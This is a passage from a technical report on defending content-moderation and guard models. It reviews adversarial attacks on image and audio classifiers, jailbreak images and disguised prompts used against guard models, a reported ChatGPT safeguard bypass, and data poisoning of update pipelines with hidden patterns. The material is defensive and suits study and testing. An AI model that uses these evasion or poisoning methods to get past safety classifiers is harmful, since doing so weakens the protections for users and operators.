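Another approach is to run two different models and distrust the result when they disagree. *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, called Multi-Shield. An ordinary image classifier assigns a label, such as "parrot". CLIP then compares the image with a short description of each possible label, such as "Picture of a parrot", and selects the closest match. If the two models agree, Multi-Shield returns the label. Otherwise, it abstains.

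Villani and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255, first with an attacker who targeted only the image classifier. They then tested an adaptive attacker who knew the whole system and tried to make both models agree on the same wrong label. The figures for attacked images count an abstention as a success:

| Image classifier | Unaltered: alone | Unaltered: with Multi-Shield | Attacked: alone | Attacked: with Multi-Shield | Adaptive attack: with Multi-Shield |
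|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.8% | 92.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 88.7% | 87.0% | 66.8% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 75.1% | 67.1% | 27.0% | 89.4% | 32.5% |

The 91.8% in the top row consists entirely of abstentions. Multi-Shield flagged those images as suspect but classified none of the attacked images correctly. Nearly all of that protection disappeared against the adaptive attacker. The adaptive results show the same pattern for the six CIFAR-10 classifiers, five of which were adversarially trained. Those five gained only 1.3 to 5.5 points from Multi-Shield, so most of their resistance came from their training.

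Results were better on some other image collections. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, adding Multi-Shield raised one otherwise undefended classifier's score from zero to 74.4%, even under adaptive attack. But the CLIP models scored zero when attacked alone, so the high combined score may partly reflect how hard it is to search for a change that fools both, and a better search might find one more often. An older detector, Deep Neural Rejection, scored 96.1% against the non-adaptive attack on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, higher than Multi-Shield, but zero against the adaptive attack.

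Multi-Shield was not designed for content moderation, where abstaining has consequences. If abstentions go to human reviewers, its 2.1-point loss on unaltered CIFAR-10 images would correspond to about 21,000 extra reviews per million uploads, compared with only 10,940 flags from the classifier in the earlier worked example. If the operator instead blocks images when Multi-Shield abstains, an attacker trying to cause false alarms only has to make the two models disagree, rather than make both detect a violation. Villani and colleagues warn that the method needs meaningful labels. A description such as "picture of a gun" should work better than "picture that violates the policy".

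### Noise and voting for multimodal models

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies noise and voting to the model that answers the user. It makes nine noisy copies of the image and runs the model on these and the original. Another model converts the answers into vectors, and a clustering method divides them into two groups by meaning. SmoothGuard then returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger group, assuming that the attack corrupts only a minority of the answers.

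The attacks paired harmful requests with an image altered to make the model comply. With noise of σ = 0.1, the average attack success rate fell from 41.4% to 23.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 3.5% to 1.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen's rate had little room to fall because it started so low. In a separate test, the attack success rate fell from 58.8% to 30.9% at σ = 0.1 and 25.8% at σ = 0.3, but more noise brought no consistent improvement. Accuracy on ordinary questions was highest with σ between 0.1 and 0.2 and declined above 0.3.

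Su and colleagues do not report an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about the noise could look for a change that worked on average across many noisy copies, as Qin and colleagues did with simulated rooms. The defence also requires ten runs of the model for each request.

An operator could use the same idea on a guard model, replacing the clustering with a simple vote on "safe" or "unsafe". However, this would not provide the guarantee of randomised smoothing. Even if all nine noisy copies got the same verdict, the operator could not be 99.9% confident that more than half of all possible noisy copies would get that verdict, so the certified radius would be zero.

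### Filtering audio

Resampling and band limits are the audio equivalents of blurring. A recording with 16,000 samples a second can hold frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. Converting it to 8,000 samples a second removes the frequencies above 4,000 hertz, including any part of the attack in that range, and converting it back does not restore them. A band limit removes frequencies with a filter, for example by keeping only the 300 to 3,400 hertz that an old telephone line carries.

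Both take little computation, but they may make speech recognition less accurate because sounds such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy at high frequencies. They could also remove part of the sound of a gunshot or a breaking window, so an operator should test the sound classifier as well as the transcript.

An attacker who knows about the filter can confine the adversarial change to the frequencies it lets through. This should be easier than making an attack that works in an unknown room, because the filter is the same every time, and Qin and colleagues' attack still worked in at least half of their simulated rooms. Testing a new filter only on old adversarial recordings would leave out this kind of attack and probably overstate the protection.

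Changing the model looks more promising. The defence by Mousavi and colleagues, described earlier, made a speech classifier much more accurate under white-box attack, but the classifier still misidentified most speakers. Su and colleagues mention two other audio defences, one that adds heavy noise to the recording and another, called SPIRIT, that modifies the model's internal activity and reportedly stopped 99% of attacks. They tested neither. SmoothGuard can in principle add noise to recordings, but they left its evaluation on audio for future work.

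### Limits, account signals and human review

An attacker who has to practise on the live service needs many attempts, and the operator can make them scarce. Suppose the operator suspends an account after three flagged uploads. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the attacker's chances are:

| Chance of success per attempt | One account, 3 attempts | Ten accounts, 30 attempts |
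|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 45% |
| 50% | 87.5% | More than 99.9% |

A limit on attempts works best alongside a classifier that is hard to fool. The limit also has to apply, as far as possible, to each person rather than each account, because otherwise someone with ten accounts gets ten times as many attempts. Phone verification, shared payment details and several new accounts on one device can help identify accounts that belong to the same person, though people in the same household may innocently share some of these.

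The limit does almost nothing against an attacker who has the classifier's weights and can test attacks on it privately, so an operator who runs a guard model with public weights unchanged should not rely on it.

During a search attack on a live service, the attacker may upload hundreds of nearly identical pictures, which a perceptual hash can group together. An operator could slow down or review an account that sends many such pictures, particularly if their scores keep approaching the threshold. People editing a photograph also upload similar versions, so a handful should not trigger a penalty. An adaptive attacker can spread the uploads over weeks and accounts, or crop and rotate the picture between attempts, but either tactic slows the search.

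Operators should penalise users carefully because of false-alarm attacks. A simple three-flag rule would treat someone who unknowingly uploads a doctored holiday photograph three times as an attacker. A reviewer should look at the picture before the operator closes the account or reports its owner to the police.

Human reviewers are good at correcting these false alarms, since small pixel changes seldom alter what they see. They are less useful against evasion, because a successful attack produces no flag and the image never reaches them. The operator has to find such images another way, such as through user reports or by reviewing unflagged uploads from accounts with recent violations.

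## How does a newly observed threat become a classifier update?

When violating content is getting past a classifier, the operator has to use a few examples to build a new version that catches similar content without blocking permitted content that resembles it. The work depends on whether the classifier missed a new form of a known harm or a kind of harm it wasn't trained to detect. Most published evidence on this process comes from text classifiers, and the most detailed account describes a single company's product.

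### New forms and new harms

These invented examples show the difference:

| | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm, unfamiliar form | A terrorist recruitment poster redrawn as a cross-stitch pattern | A violent threat sung as a lullaby |
| New harm, ordinary form | A product photo of a drug that became illegal last month | A cheerful advert for a type of betting site that the policy has just banned |

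The policy already forbids the poster and the threat, and the classifier probably catches plainer versions of both. The operator can convert its existing labelled examples into the new form, for instance by redrawing other posters as cross-stitch.

The drug photo and the betting advert look and sound like ordinary advertising, so a system that searches for unusual inputs may never flag them. Old examples are also less useful for these cases. Someone first has to decide what the policy now forbids, and whether it still permits a news report that shows the same drug.

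### From report to release

For the betting advert, the process might go like this:

1. **Confirm.** A reviewer checks that the advert violates the policy and that the classifier missed it. If the classifier works from a transcript, the reviewer also checks whether the speech recogniser garbled the name of the site.
2. **Collect.** The team gathers more examples from user reports, customer complaints, its own hostile testing and routine sampling of traffic. It sets some aside for the final test.
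3. **Label.** Reviewers agree on a written definition before they label anything. It might forbid promoting the site but permit mentioning it in a sports report.
4. **Add permitted near-matches.** These could include warnings about gambling addiction and news about betting companies. Without them, the classifier may learn to flag any recording that mentions betting.
5. **Retrain or change the policy text.** A fixed-category classifier needs training. A guard model may only need a new sentence in its written policy.
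6. **Test.** The team runs the new version on the examples it set aside, on permitted near-matches and on older material.
7. **Release.** The new version replaces the old one, which the operator keeps in case it has to switch back.

The collected examples need to vary, because a fix built around one prompt or file may block little else. In June 2026, OpenAI added safeguards against an innocent-looking prompt that made ChatGPT generate violent and sexualised images. Researchers found that small changes to the prompt still got past the safeguards, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026).

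### How Sangfor finds new threats

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of an update process. Its system, SESG, updates a guard model sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor. It handles only text, in Chinese and English. Two of the researchers work for Sangfor and the lead author did the work as an intern there, so the results are partly a vendor's report on its own product.

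From the start, SESG treats new forms and new harms differently. For new forms, Sangfor's security staff collect techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums. They write a description of each technique and add at least 30 examples.

New harms mostly come to light when customers complain. A bank, for example, might notice that the guard model is passing requests for help with gambling. SESG also searches for new subjects automatically. An embedding model converts each conversation into a vector, and the software compares it with the ten most similar conversations in the training data:

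novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 nearest training examples

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the ten nearest examples have an average similarity of 0.9, the novelty score is 0.1, and if the average is 0.6, the score is 0.4.

To set the threshold, the software scores every training example against the rest and takes the 99th percentile. About 10,000 of every million conversations will therefore exceed it even if nothing has changed. SESG groups the high-scoring conversations by similarity and sends the staff only groups of at least 30. The staff decide whether each group represents a new harm, a harmless change in what customers discuss, or noise.

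This method suits harms that involve a new subject. It might do worse on one threat in the study, false claims about which country a territory belongs to, because users often put the claim inside a trivial question. One such question is about hot pot, and its vector could easily lie close to those of ordinary food questions. A rare but serious harm might also never produce 30 similar conversations, so the operator still needs a way to act on a single report.

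### Generating pairs and concentrating on errors

Once the staff confirm a threat, SESG generates about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half permitted. When the threat is a new form of request, a language model works out rewriting rules from examples and applies them to plain requests from an archive of more than 100,000 that Sangfor's staff have already labelled. A harmless question rewritten in classical Chinese stays harmless, so the guard model can learn that the style alone is not a violation.

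For a new harm, the language models write new requests on that subject. Each permitted request closely resembles a prohibited one. A prohibited request might ask for a betting strategy, while its permitted counterpart asks how to discourage someone from gambling. Ming and colleagues use these close matches because a guard model trained on unrelated permitted text could separate permitted from prohibited requests by subject alone.

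Another model checks the labels using the definition that the staff approved. The deployed guard model then classifies each example eight times. SESG counts an example as hard if the guard model gets it wrong even once, or if the model's average confidence is 0.8 or lower. It keeps every hard example and only some of the easy ones.

The number of easy examples depends on where the guard model makes its mistakes. On the label it handles worse, SESG keeps one easy example for every four hard ones. On the label it handles better, it keeps one for every two. The published totals for gambling imply the following numbers:

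| Label | Hard examples kept | Easy examples kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, which the guard model mostly missed | 1,520 | 380 | 1,900 |
| Permitted, which it handled better | 560 | 280 | 840 |
| Both | 2,080 | 660 | 2,740 |

The training set still leans heavily toward the harmful examples that the old version missed, but the extra permitted ones limit false alarms. Ming and colleagues compared this selection with several alternatives:

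| Training examples for the gambling update | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard model) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 52.4% |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 90.1% |
| SESG's selection | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.6% |
| Same method with the two rates reversed | 96.6% | 8.0% | 94.0% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.3% |

Keeping some easy examples clearly matters, but the evidence for this particular balance is weaker. In the update for role-play, where users wrap a harmful request in a fictional scene, reversing the rates lowered F1 by only 1.2 points and slightly improved the false positive rate. Training on the full batch also worked about as well as SESG's selection in both updates. The main benefit of selection is a smaller training set, which saves computing time in every later round because SESG retrains on all the examples it has kept.

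### The release rule

Each round starts again from the original language model rather than from the last guard model. If a round goes badly, Sangfor can discard it without leaving traces in the next version. SESG then follows these rules:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90%, it generates more training data.
- If F1 is at least 95% and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points, it releases the new version.
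- Otherwise, it runs a further training stage that penalises missed violations more heavily than false alarms, then tests again.

Sangfor's staff take over if a threat fails twice. Two of the six rounds described in detail needed the extra training stage.

Releasing a classifier based on its F1 score alone is risky. Before its update, the guard model wrongly flagged 66.9% of permitted role-play requests, yet its F1 on role-play was 84.1%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and permitted items, a version with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate would just pass the 95% rule. But when violations are rare, almost all of that version's flags could be wrong, as in the earlier worked example. An operator would do better to set separate limits for recall and the false positive rate.

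The rule also compares each version only with the one before it, so the score for a threat could fall four points in each of five rounds, 20 in total, without blocking a release. F1 can also stay steady despite negative flips, which are items the old version judged correctly and the new one gets wrong.

### Six updates in two months

Ming and colleagues call the original guard model v0 and the later versions v1 to v6. The table gives F1 for each threat, in the order in which Sangfor dealt with them:

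| Threat | Kind | v0 | Last version before its own update | First version after it | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | New form | 72.7% | 72.7% (v0) | 96.7% (v1) | 96.2% |
| False territorial claims | New harm | 21.6% | 24.6% (v1) | 99.0% (v2) | 99.1% |
| Dangerous false advice | New harm | 61.0% | 70.0% (v2) | 99.2% (v3) | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | New harm | 52.4% | 60.0% (v3) | 98.6% (v4) | 98.2% |
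| Role-play | New form | 84.1% | 87.3% (v4) | 98.4% (v5) | 97.9% |
| Requests hidden in mathematical symbols | New form | 58.0% | 68.7% (v5) | 97.0% (v6) | 97.0% |

Earlier updates helped a little with later threats, but every threat needed its own update. The gains lasted, as no threat's score fell by more than about half a point between its own update and v6. F1 on six general safety benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points from v0 to v6.

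The test items came mainly from real customer traffic and were separate from the examples that started each round. The researchers also reproduced a published attack for each of the three new forms, to check that SESG had not simply learned the habits of Sangfor's customers. v6 had F1 scores of 94.0%, 97.1% and 92.4% on these attacks.

The guard model scored much higher than other developers' guard models, including some five times its size. The comparison is partly unfair. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of only 0.9% on false territorial claims, but its developer probably never meant it to enforce Chinese rules about such claims.

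A round took 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training stage, and about two of those hours were human work. The same job took Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours by hand. From April to June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 threats, while the staff had previously closed three or four a month. The one it did not close was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that generate SESG's examples handle poorly.

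These times start when staff begin to confirm a threat. They exclude any wait for release approval and the days or weeks in which violating content may get past the classifier unnoticed. For a harm that looks ordinary, that unnoticed period could easily be longer than the update.

### Updates without a person in the loop

SESG depends on people to confirm each threat. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that step for text in *AdaptiveGuard*. Their small guard model measures how far each prompt's internal vector is from the average vectors of the safe and unsafe prompts in its training data. If a prompt is unusually far from both, the system treats it as a new kind of attack and adjusts a small set of added weights.

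The detector found 95.5% of 1,050 harmful prompts that the researchers had disguised in ten ways, such as by encoding them or translating them into Zulu. The guard model needed a median of only two examples to reach its best result on a new disguise, and its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, F1 on ordinary prompts fell to 80%.

However, every disguised prompt in these tests was harmful. A guard model that learned to block anything in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text, would get a perfect score but also block harmless Base64. The published precision and recall imply that the detector also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. An operator who let each of these false alarms trigger an update could teach the guard model many errors.

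Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats. Its detector did not respond to false territorial claims or dangerous false advice, so the guard model never adapted to them and had F1 scores of 18.8% and 70.1%, respectively. The detector did respond to gambling, the other new harm, and to all three new forms, though it marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as unusual. To make the comparison fair, the researchers still trained the guard model on the full batch for those four threats. It then had an F1 of 86.4% on gambling and 92.5% to 94.5% on the new forms. A competing team ran this comparison, but the two failures are what one would expect from a detector that looks for strange inputs.

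Another way to automate the process is to generate attacks before real users find them. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that collects ways of disguising text prompts, combines them and learns from failed attempts. In each round, it attacks the current guard model, which then trains on the results. The guard model's average recall over nine sets of harmful prompts reached 95.0%, compared with 89.6% when it trained on a fixed collection of attacks from the same attacker.

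The researchers also kept some families of disguise out of training. The guard model still improved against these, with the attack success rate falling from 54% against an early version to 26% against a late one.

Qi and colleagues provide the best evidence for including permitted near-matches. They disguised harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, then measured the effect of leaving these out:

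| Permitted examples in training | Everyday questions passed | Harmless requests that sound harmful passed |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised and plain | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Plain only | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| None | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Removing the disguised permitted examples raised recall, so a team that tested only on harmful prompts would have chosen the worse guard model.

DARWIN finds new disguises for requests that somebody has already labelled as harmful. It would not detect that a new drug has become illegal or that a customer now objects to betting adverts. It can therefore replace some of the search for new disguises, but most of the search for new kinds of harm would still be needed.

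### Changing the policy instead of the model

If the guard model can already recognise the content, the operator may only need to change the written policy. This should work better for new kinds of harm than for known harms in a new form. For example, the guard model may already recognise a betting advert and lack only a rule against it. But a policy that forbids terrorist recruitment already covers the cross-stitch poster, so rewording the policy probably won't help if the guard model can't tell what the pattern shows.

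*PolicyShiftGuard* tests whether image guard models follow such changes. The test has 2,000 combinations of an image and a set of policies, built from 265 images and 28 policies. Nearly every image is permitted under some policies and forbidden under others. For example, a medical policy might permit a nude picture in an anatomy lesson, while a family service's policy forbids all nudity.

To label the images, three vision-language models recorded facts about each one, such as whether it showed exposed body parts or a medical setting. Software then took the majority answer for each fact and applied the policy as a fixed rule. If an operator's policy changed, the software could relabel the whole archive from the stored facts. But if the new policy depended on a fact that nobody had recorded, such as whether an image showed a newly banned symbol, the archive would need fresh annotation.

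Besides accuracy, the study reports a paired score. The guard model gets credit only if it permits an image under one policy and also blocks the same image under another. Half the test used policies similar to those in the new guard model's initial training, and half used policies held back from training:

| Model | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, new policies | Paired score, familiar policies | Paired score, new policies | Seconds per image |
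|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 86.3% | 69.9% | 73.8% | 70.4% | 0.16 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 3B | 86.6% | 61.1% | 79.0% | 50.5% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 70.1% | 78.3% | 45.4% | 55.9% | 5.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 42.7% | 48.4% | 1.04 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 51.4% | 50.2% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 0.13 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 50.7% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 0.28 |

The existing guard models were barely above 50% accurate and almost never changed their verdicts correctly when the policy changed. An operator who edits the policy text for one of these models might assume the new rule is in force when it has little effect on the model's verdicts.

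The 7-billion-parameter PolicyShiftGuard was much better at following changes, but it still got three in ten items wrong under new policies. Gemini 3 Flash got fewer wrong but took about 36 times as long. Editing the policy is therefore a quick first response that still needs testing. The operator can put the new wording in place, test it on labelled examples and start retraining if the results aren't good enough.

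PolicyShiftGuard follows new policies largely because of paired training. Each pair presented the same image under a policy that permits it and one that forbids it, and a training objective pushed the two scores apart. Without that objective, the larger version's average F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%. SESG similarly keeps the subject of a request the same and changes only its purpose. PolicyShiftGuard was tested only on still images and mostly with English policies, so it is unclear whether the same training would work for audio or video.

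### Poisoned reports

An update process that learns from reports gives attackers another way to manipulate the classifier. They could report harmless content as violating, perhaps to get a rival's adverts or a political symbol blocked. They could also appeal against correct flags, hoping the operator will add violating content to its permitted examples. Security researchers call this data poisoning.

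In SESG, thirty conversations are enough to bring a subject to the staff's attention, and one person with several accounts could easily produce that many. If the staff confirmed a false threat planted this way, SESG would turn it into about 4,000 training examples and keep many of them in every later round. Ming and colleagues require human confirmation partly for this reason, and they argue that it makes the process hard to poison. That seems plausible for crude attempts, but they don't support it with a test result.

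Attackers can poison training data with patterns in images or audio that reviewers won't notice. Suppose an attacker submits many harmless pictures that the classifier wrongly flags, all with the same faint pattern in one corner. Reviewers correctly label them permitted, and the next version of the classifier, trained on these labels, may learn that the pattern indicates permitted content. The attacker could then add the pattern to violating pictures. Because the labels are correct, rechecking them would not reveal the attack.

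Operators can make poisoning harder by limiting how many training examples come from one person and requiring reports from several unconnected sources before starting an update. The final test set should contain examples the team found independently, since a test drawn from the same false reports would make the poisoned update look successful.

Recording the source of every example also helps. Because SESG retrains from the original model, Sangfor could remove a poisoned batch and train again. In AdaptiveGuard's more realistic test, one guard model learned ten attack disguises in sequence, so removing an early mistake would probably mean repeating every later update.

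### What an image or audio version would need

None of the studies above runs the full process on images or audio. The same steps should work for both, but several of SESG's tools would need replacements.

Measuring novelty would be harder, because a single vector for a whole picture may change a lot when a new art style becomes popular but hardly at all when a small extremist symbol appears on someone's shirt. An operator could compute separate vectors for the picture and for the objects in it. A recording might similarly need separate vectors for the words, the voice and the background sounds.

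Converting old examples into a new form is also riskier with pictures than with text, because the conversion can remove the violation. When Qu and colleagues repainted unsafe images and arranged them into grids, only 17 originals remained after quality checks. SESG can apply rewriting rules to tens of thousands of text requests. An image version would need a similarly large archive of violating pictures, and people to check that each picture still violates the policy after conversion.

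Synthetic data may not match real traffic either. A team could use an image generator to produce near-matches and a voice generator to read out new threats. But classifiers can score very differently on real and generated material, as OmniGuard did on speech, so the final test should consist of real examples even if most of the training data is synthetic. For child sexual abuse material, the legal limits on test images apply to training examples too, so a company would also need an authorised organisation to do the training.

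Labels have to cover combinations too. If a video violates the policy only because of its soundtrack, a label on the whole video is no use for training the frame classifier. The team would need separate labels for the picture, the sound and the two together, along with near-matches that change one part at a time. For the earlier video of a front door, one near-match could keep the picture and replace the voice with an estate agent's description.

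Training on video would also take longer. In SESG, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about six hours per round on eight high-end processors. At 100 tokens each, 4,000 text requests would contain 400,000 tokens. At 20 frames per video and 256 tokens per frame, 4,000 videos would contain about 20 million, roughly 50 times as many. Retraining from scratch every round might then be too slow for an urgent threat. An operator could instead train a small classifier for the new threat on top of an existing encoder, run it alongside the main classifier, and add the new examples to the main classifier's training data at its next full retraining.

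## How can an update be kept from breaking what already worked?

Retraining a classifier to catch a new threat also changes its verdicts on unrelated items, and some of those changes are mistakes. An operator can compare the old and new versions item by item, train the new one to agree with the old one where the old one was right, and set conditions that a version must meet before and during release. The training methods were developed on everyday photographs, tiny research images and text, so it is unclear how well they would work for content classifiers.

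### Counting the flips

A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse.

negative flip rate = negative flips ÷ all items in the regression set

The regression set is the fixed, labelled collection on which the operator runs every new version. Suppose it has 10,000 images:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
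|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,900 | 300 | 9,200 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Total | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |

Errors fell from 800 to 600, but half of the new version's errors are on inputs the old version classified correctly. The negative flip rate is 3%.

The overall figures can also hide damage to a single category. Suppose 400 of the images test for self-harm, with 10 positive flips and 40 negative flips among them. The new version gets 30 fewer of the 400 right, a loss of 7.5 percentage points. It gains 2.4 points on the other 9,600 images, so the total still improves.

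The operator should count newly missed violations separately from newly flagged permitted images, because they harm different people. Having someone look at each negative flip also helps. Some will be labelling errors that the new version has exposed, and checking 300 images takes far less time than checking 10,000. If the policy has changed, the team needs to relabel the affected items before counting flips. Otherwise a newly banned betting advert would count as a negative flip when the new version correctly flags it.

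### Telling a real decline from chance

McNemar's test, mentioned earlier, counts only the flips. If the two versions were equally good, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b positive flips and c negative ones, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If the versions are equally good, this exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

| | Positive flips | Negative flips | Statistic | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
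|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 images | 500 | 300 | 50 | Less than one in a billion |
| Self-harm category | 10 | 40 | 18 | About one in 40,000 |

The overall improvement and the decline in the self-harm category are therefore both very unlikely to be chance.

The formula is unreliable when there are only a few flips. For Images 2.5, OpenAI used the exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. Even that version cannot reach the 5% level with fewer than six flips, because five flips that all go the same way have a probability of 6.3%, while six have a probability of 3.1%. In the wrongdoing category, where the old system seems to have failed six times, a new version would have had to fail at least 12 times before the decline could be statistically significant.

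For a release decision, it is more useful to ask how large the decline could be. For a category of n items, an approximate 95% interval is:

decline = (c − b) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)² ÷ n) ÷ n

For the self-harm category this gives 7.5 points, plus or minus 3.4. Suppose another category of 400 images has 5 positive and 8 negative flips. The difference is not significant under McNemar's test, but the interval runs from a gain of 1.0 point to a loss of 2.5. An operator who will accept a loss of at most 2 points does not yet have enough evidence to release this version.

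Testing many categories also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed in 20 independent categories, there is about a 64% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant change at the 5% level. OpenAI did not adjust its results for this, which seems reasonable for a release check because a false alarm only means testing the category again on fresh items.

### Comparing versions at the same false positive rate

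Retraining changes a classifier's scores, so a threshold of 0.80 may be stricter or looser on the new version than on the old one. These invented figures show how misleading that can be:

| Version | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.80 | 1% | 90% |
| New | 0.80 | 3% | 94% |
| New | 0.91 | 1% | 88% |
| Old | 0.62 | 3% | 95% |

If the operator leaves the threshold at 0.80, recall appears to rise by 4 points, but the new version also flags three times as many permitted images. If the thresholds are set so that both versions have the same false positive rate, whether the original rate or the tripled one, the old version catches more violations.

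The operator should therefore give each version the threshold that produces the same false positive rate on the same permitted items, and then compare recall. This requires many permitted items, because at a rate of 1%, a set of 1,000 would produce only about 10 flags, and chance could easily make that 5 or 15. A set of 10,000 would produce about 100, give or take 20. These items should be separate from the regression set, so that the threshold isn't fitted to the data used for the test.

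Two versions of a classifier can have the same overall false positive rate but differ within categories. A new version might flag fewer holiday photographs and many more medical ones while the overall rate stays at 1%. Each category therefore needs its own recall figure and its own false positive rate, measured on permitted content that closely resembles violations. If a guard model returns only "safe" or "unsafe", the operator has no threshold to adjust and has to weigh any gain in recall against any rise in false positives.

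### Why new versions make new mistakes

Some flips occur even without a deliberate change to the model. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image-recognition networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would cause a negative flip rate of about 5.2% with no gain in accuracy. Replacing AlexNet with a far more accurate network still caused a rate of about 3%. An operator who required zero negative flips would probably never be able to release an update.

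Adding training data doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) simulated a team that labels a new batch of images each round and retrains. As accuracy rose, the negative flip rate fell on CIFAR-10 but rose on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. When they varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes, the rate fell over time with 5 or 20 classes and rose with 50 or 100. It also rose when some classes were rare in training but common in the test. These are small research images, but many content classifiers also have many categories and very few examples of some.

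Benkert and colleagues also tried adding different kinds of images to the training data, using labels that a real team would not yet have. Adding recent negative flips raised accuracy about as much as adding images that both versions got wrong, and it led to fewer negative flips in later rounds. A team that finds a cluster of negative flips should probably label more images like them.

### Training the new version to agree with the old one

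Positive-congruent training means training a new version to reduce its overall errors and its negative flips at the same time. Yan and colleagues' main method adds a penalty for departing from the old version's scores:

loss = ordinary loss + [α + β × (1 if the old version was right, otherwise 0)] × ½‖s_new − s_old‖²

s_new and s_old are lists of the raw scores that the two versions give an image before converting them to probabilities. In the main tests, α was 1 and β was 5. Suppose the old version's scores are 3 for "violating" and −1 for "permitted", and the new version's are 2 and 0. The distance term is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. If the old version was right, the penalty is (1 + 5) × 1 = 6. If the old version was wrong, the penalty is 1, which makes the mistake easier to correct in the new version.

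The results on ImageNet were:

| What changed in the new version | Error rate, ordinary training | Error rate, with the penalty | Negative flips, ordinary training | Negative flips, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random starting weights | 30.3% | 30.5% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Larger network | 25.9% | 26.5% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Twice as much training data | 23.7% | 24.8% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
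| Larger network and twice the data | 23.8% | 27.9% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Twice as many classes | 23.7% | 25.1% | 8.1% | 7.4% |

The method clearly reduces negative flips but gives up some of the improvement. Yan and colleagues call the increase in errors slight, which is fair for the first two rows. In the fourth row, however, the method would make about 409 more errors per 10,000 images to avoid 112 negative flips.

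The penalty helped least in the last row, which is the test closest to adding a category for a new harm. Each network in that test had to assign every image to a single class, so the new classes competed with the old ones. A content classifier that scores every category separately might be affected less, though Yan and colleagues did not test one.

The weights need tuning. With α at 0 and β at 1, so that the penalty applied only where the old version was right, the negative flip rate was still 5.3%. With β at 20 it was 6.9%, higher than with no penalty. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks in each version gave the lowest rate, 1.7%, but running 16 networks on every upload would cost too much for most services.

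A cheaper method needs no change to training. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, started from the old model's weights, trained on the old and new data together, and then mixed the two sets of weights:

final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

With a suitable α, mixing the old and new models' weights reduced negative flips by a factor of up to three and kept the new model's accuracy in all but one of the experiments. The experiments covered only text classifiers, for news articles and requests to virtual assistants. Mixing weights requires two models of the same design, so it can't help an operator who is switching to a different one. Simply starting from the old model's weights also reduced flips, but SESG loses this benefit because it restarts from the original language model each round.

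### Flips under attack

An update can also make a classifier easier to fool on particular images, even if the new version is harder to fool on average. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, use the term "robustness negative flip" for an image on which the tester found no successful attack against the old version but finds one against the new.

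The tester has to run the attack again for each version. For an image that the old version withstood, the only saved attack is a failed attempt. That attempt followed the old version's gradient, which may point in a useless direction for the new one. Reusing the saved attempts would probably miss many of the new version's weaknesses and make it look more robust than it is. Attacks that succeeded against the old version still belong in the regression set, because real attackers reuse what worked, but the tester should report their results separately.

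Testers also need to attack both versions with the same method, budget and number of steps, because a stronger attack on one version could make it look weaker than it is. They should attack the old version twice from different random starting points to see how many apparent flips come from chance in the search.

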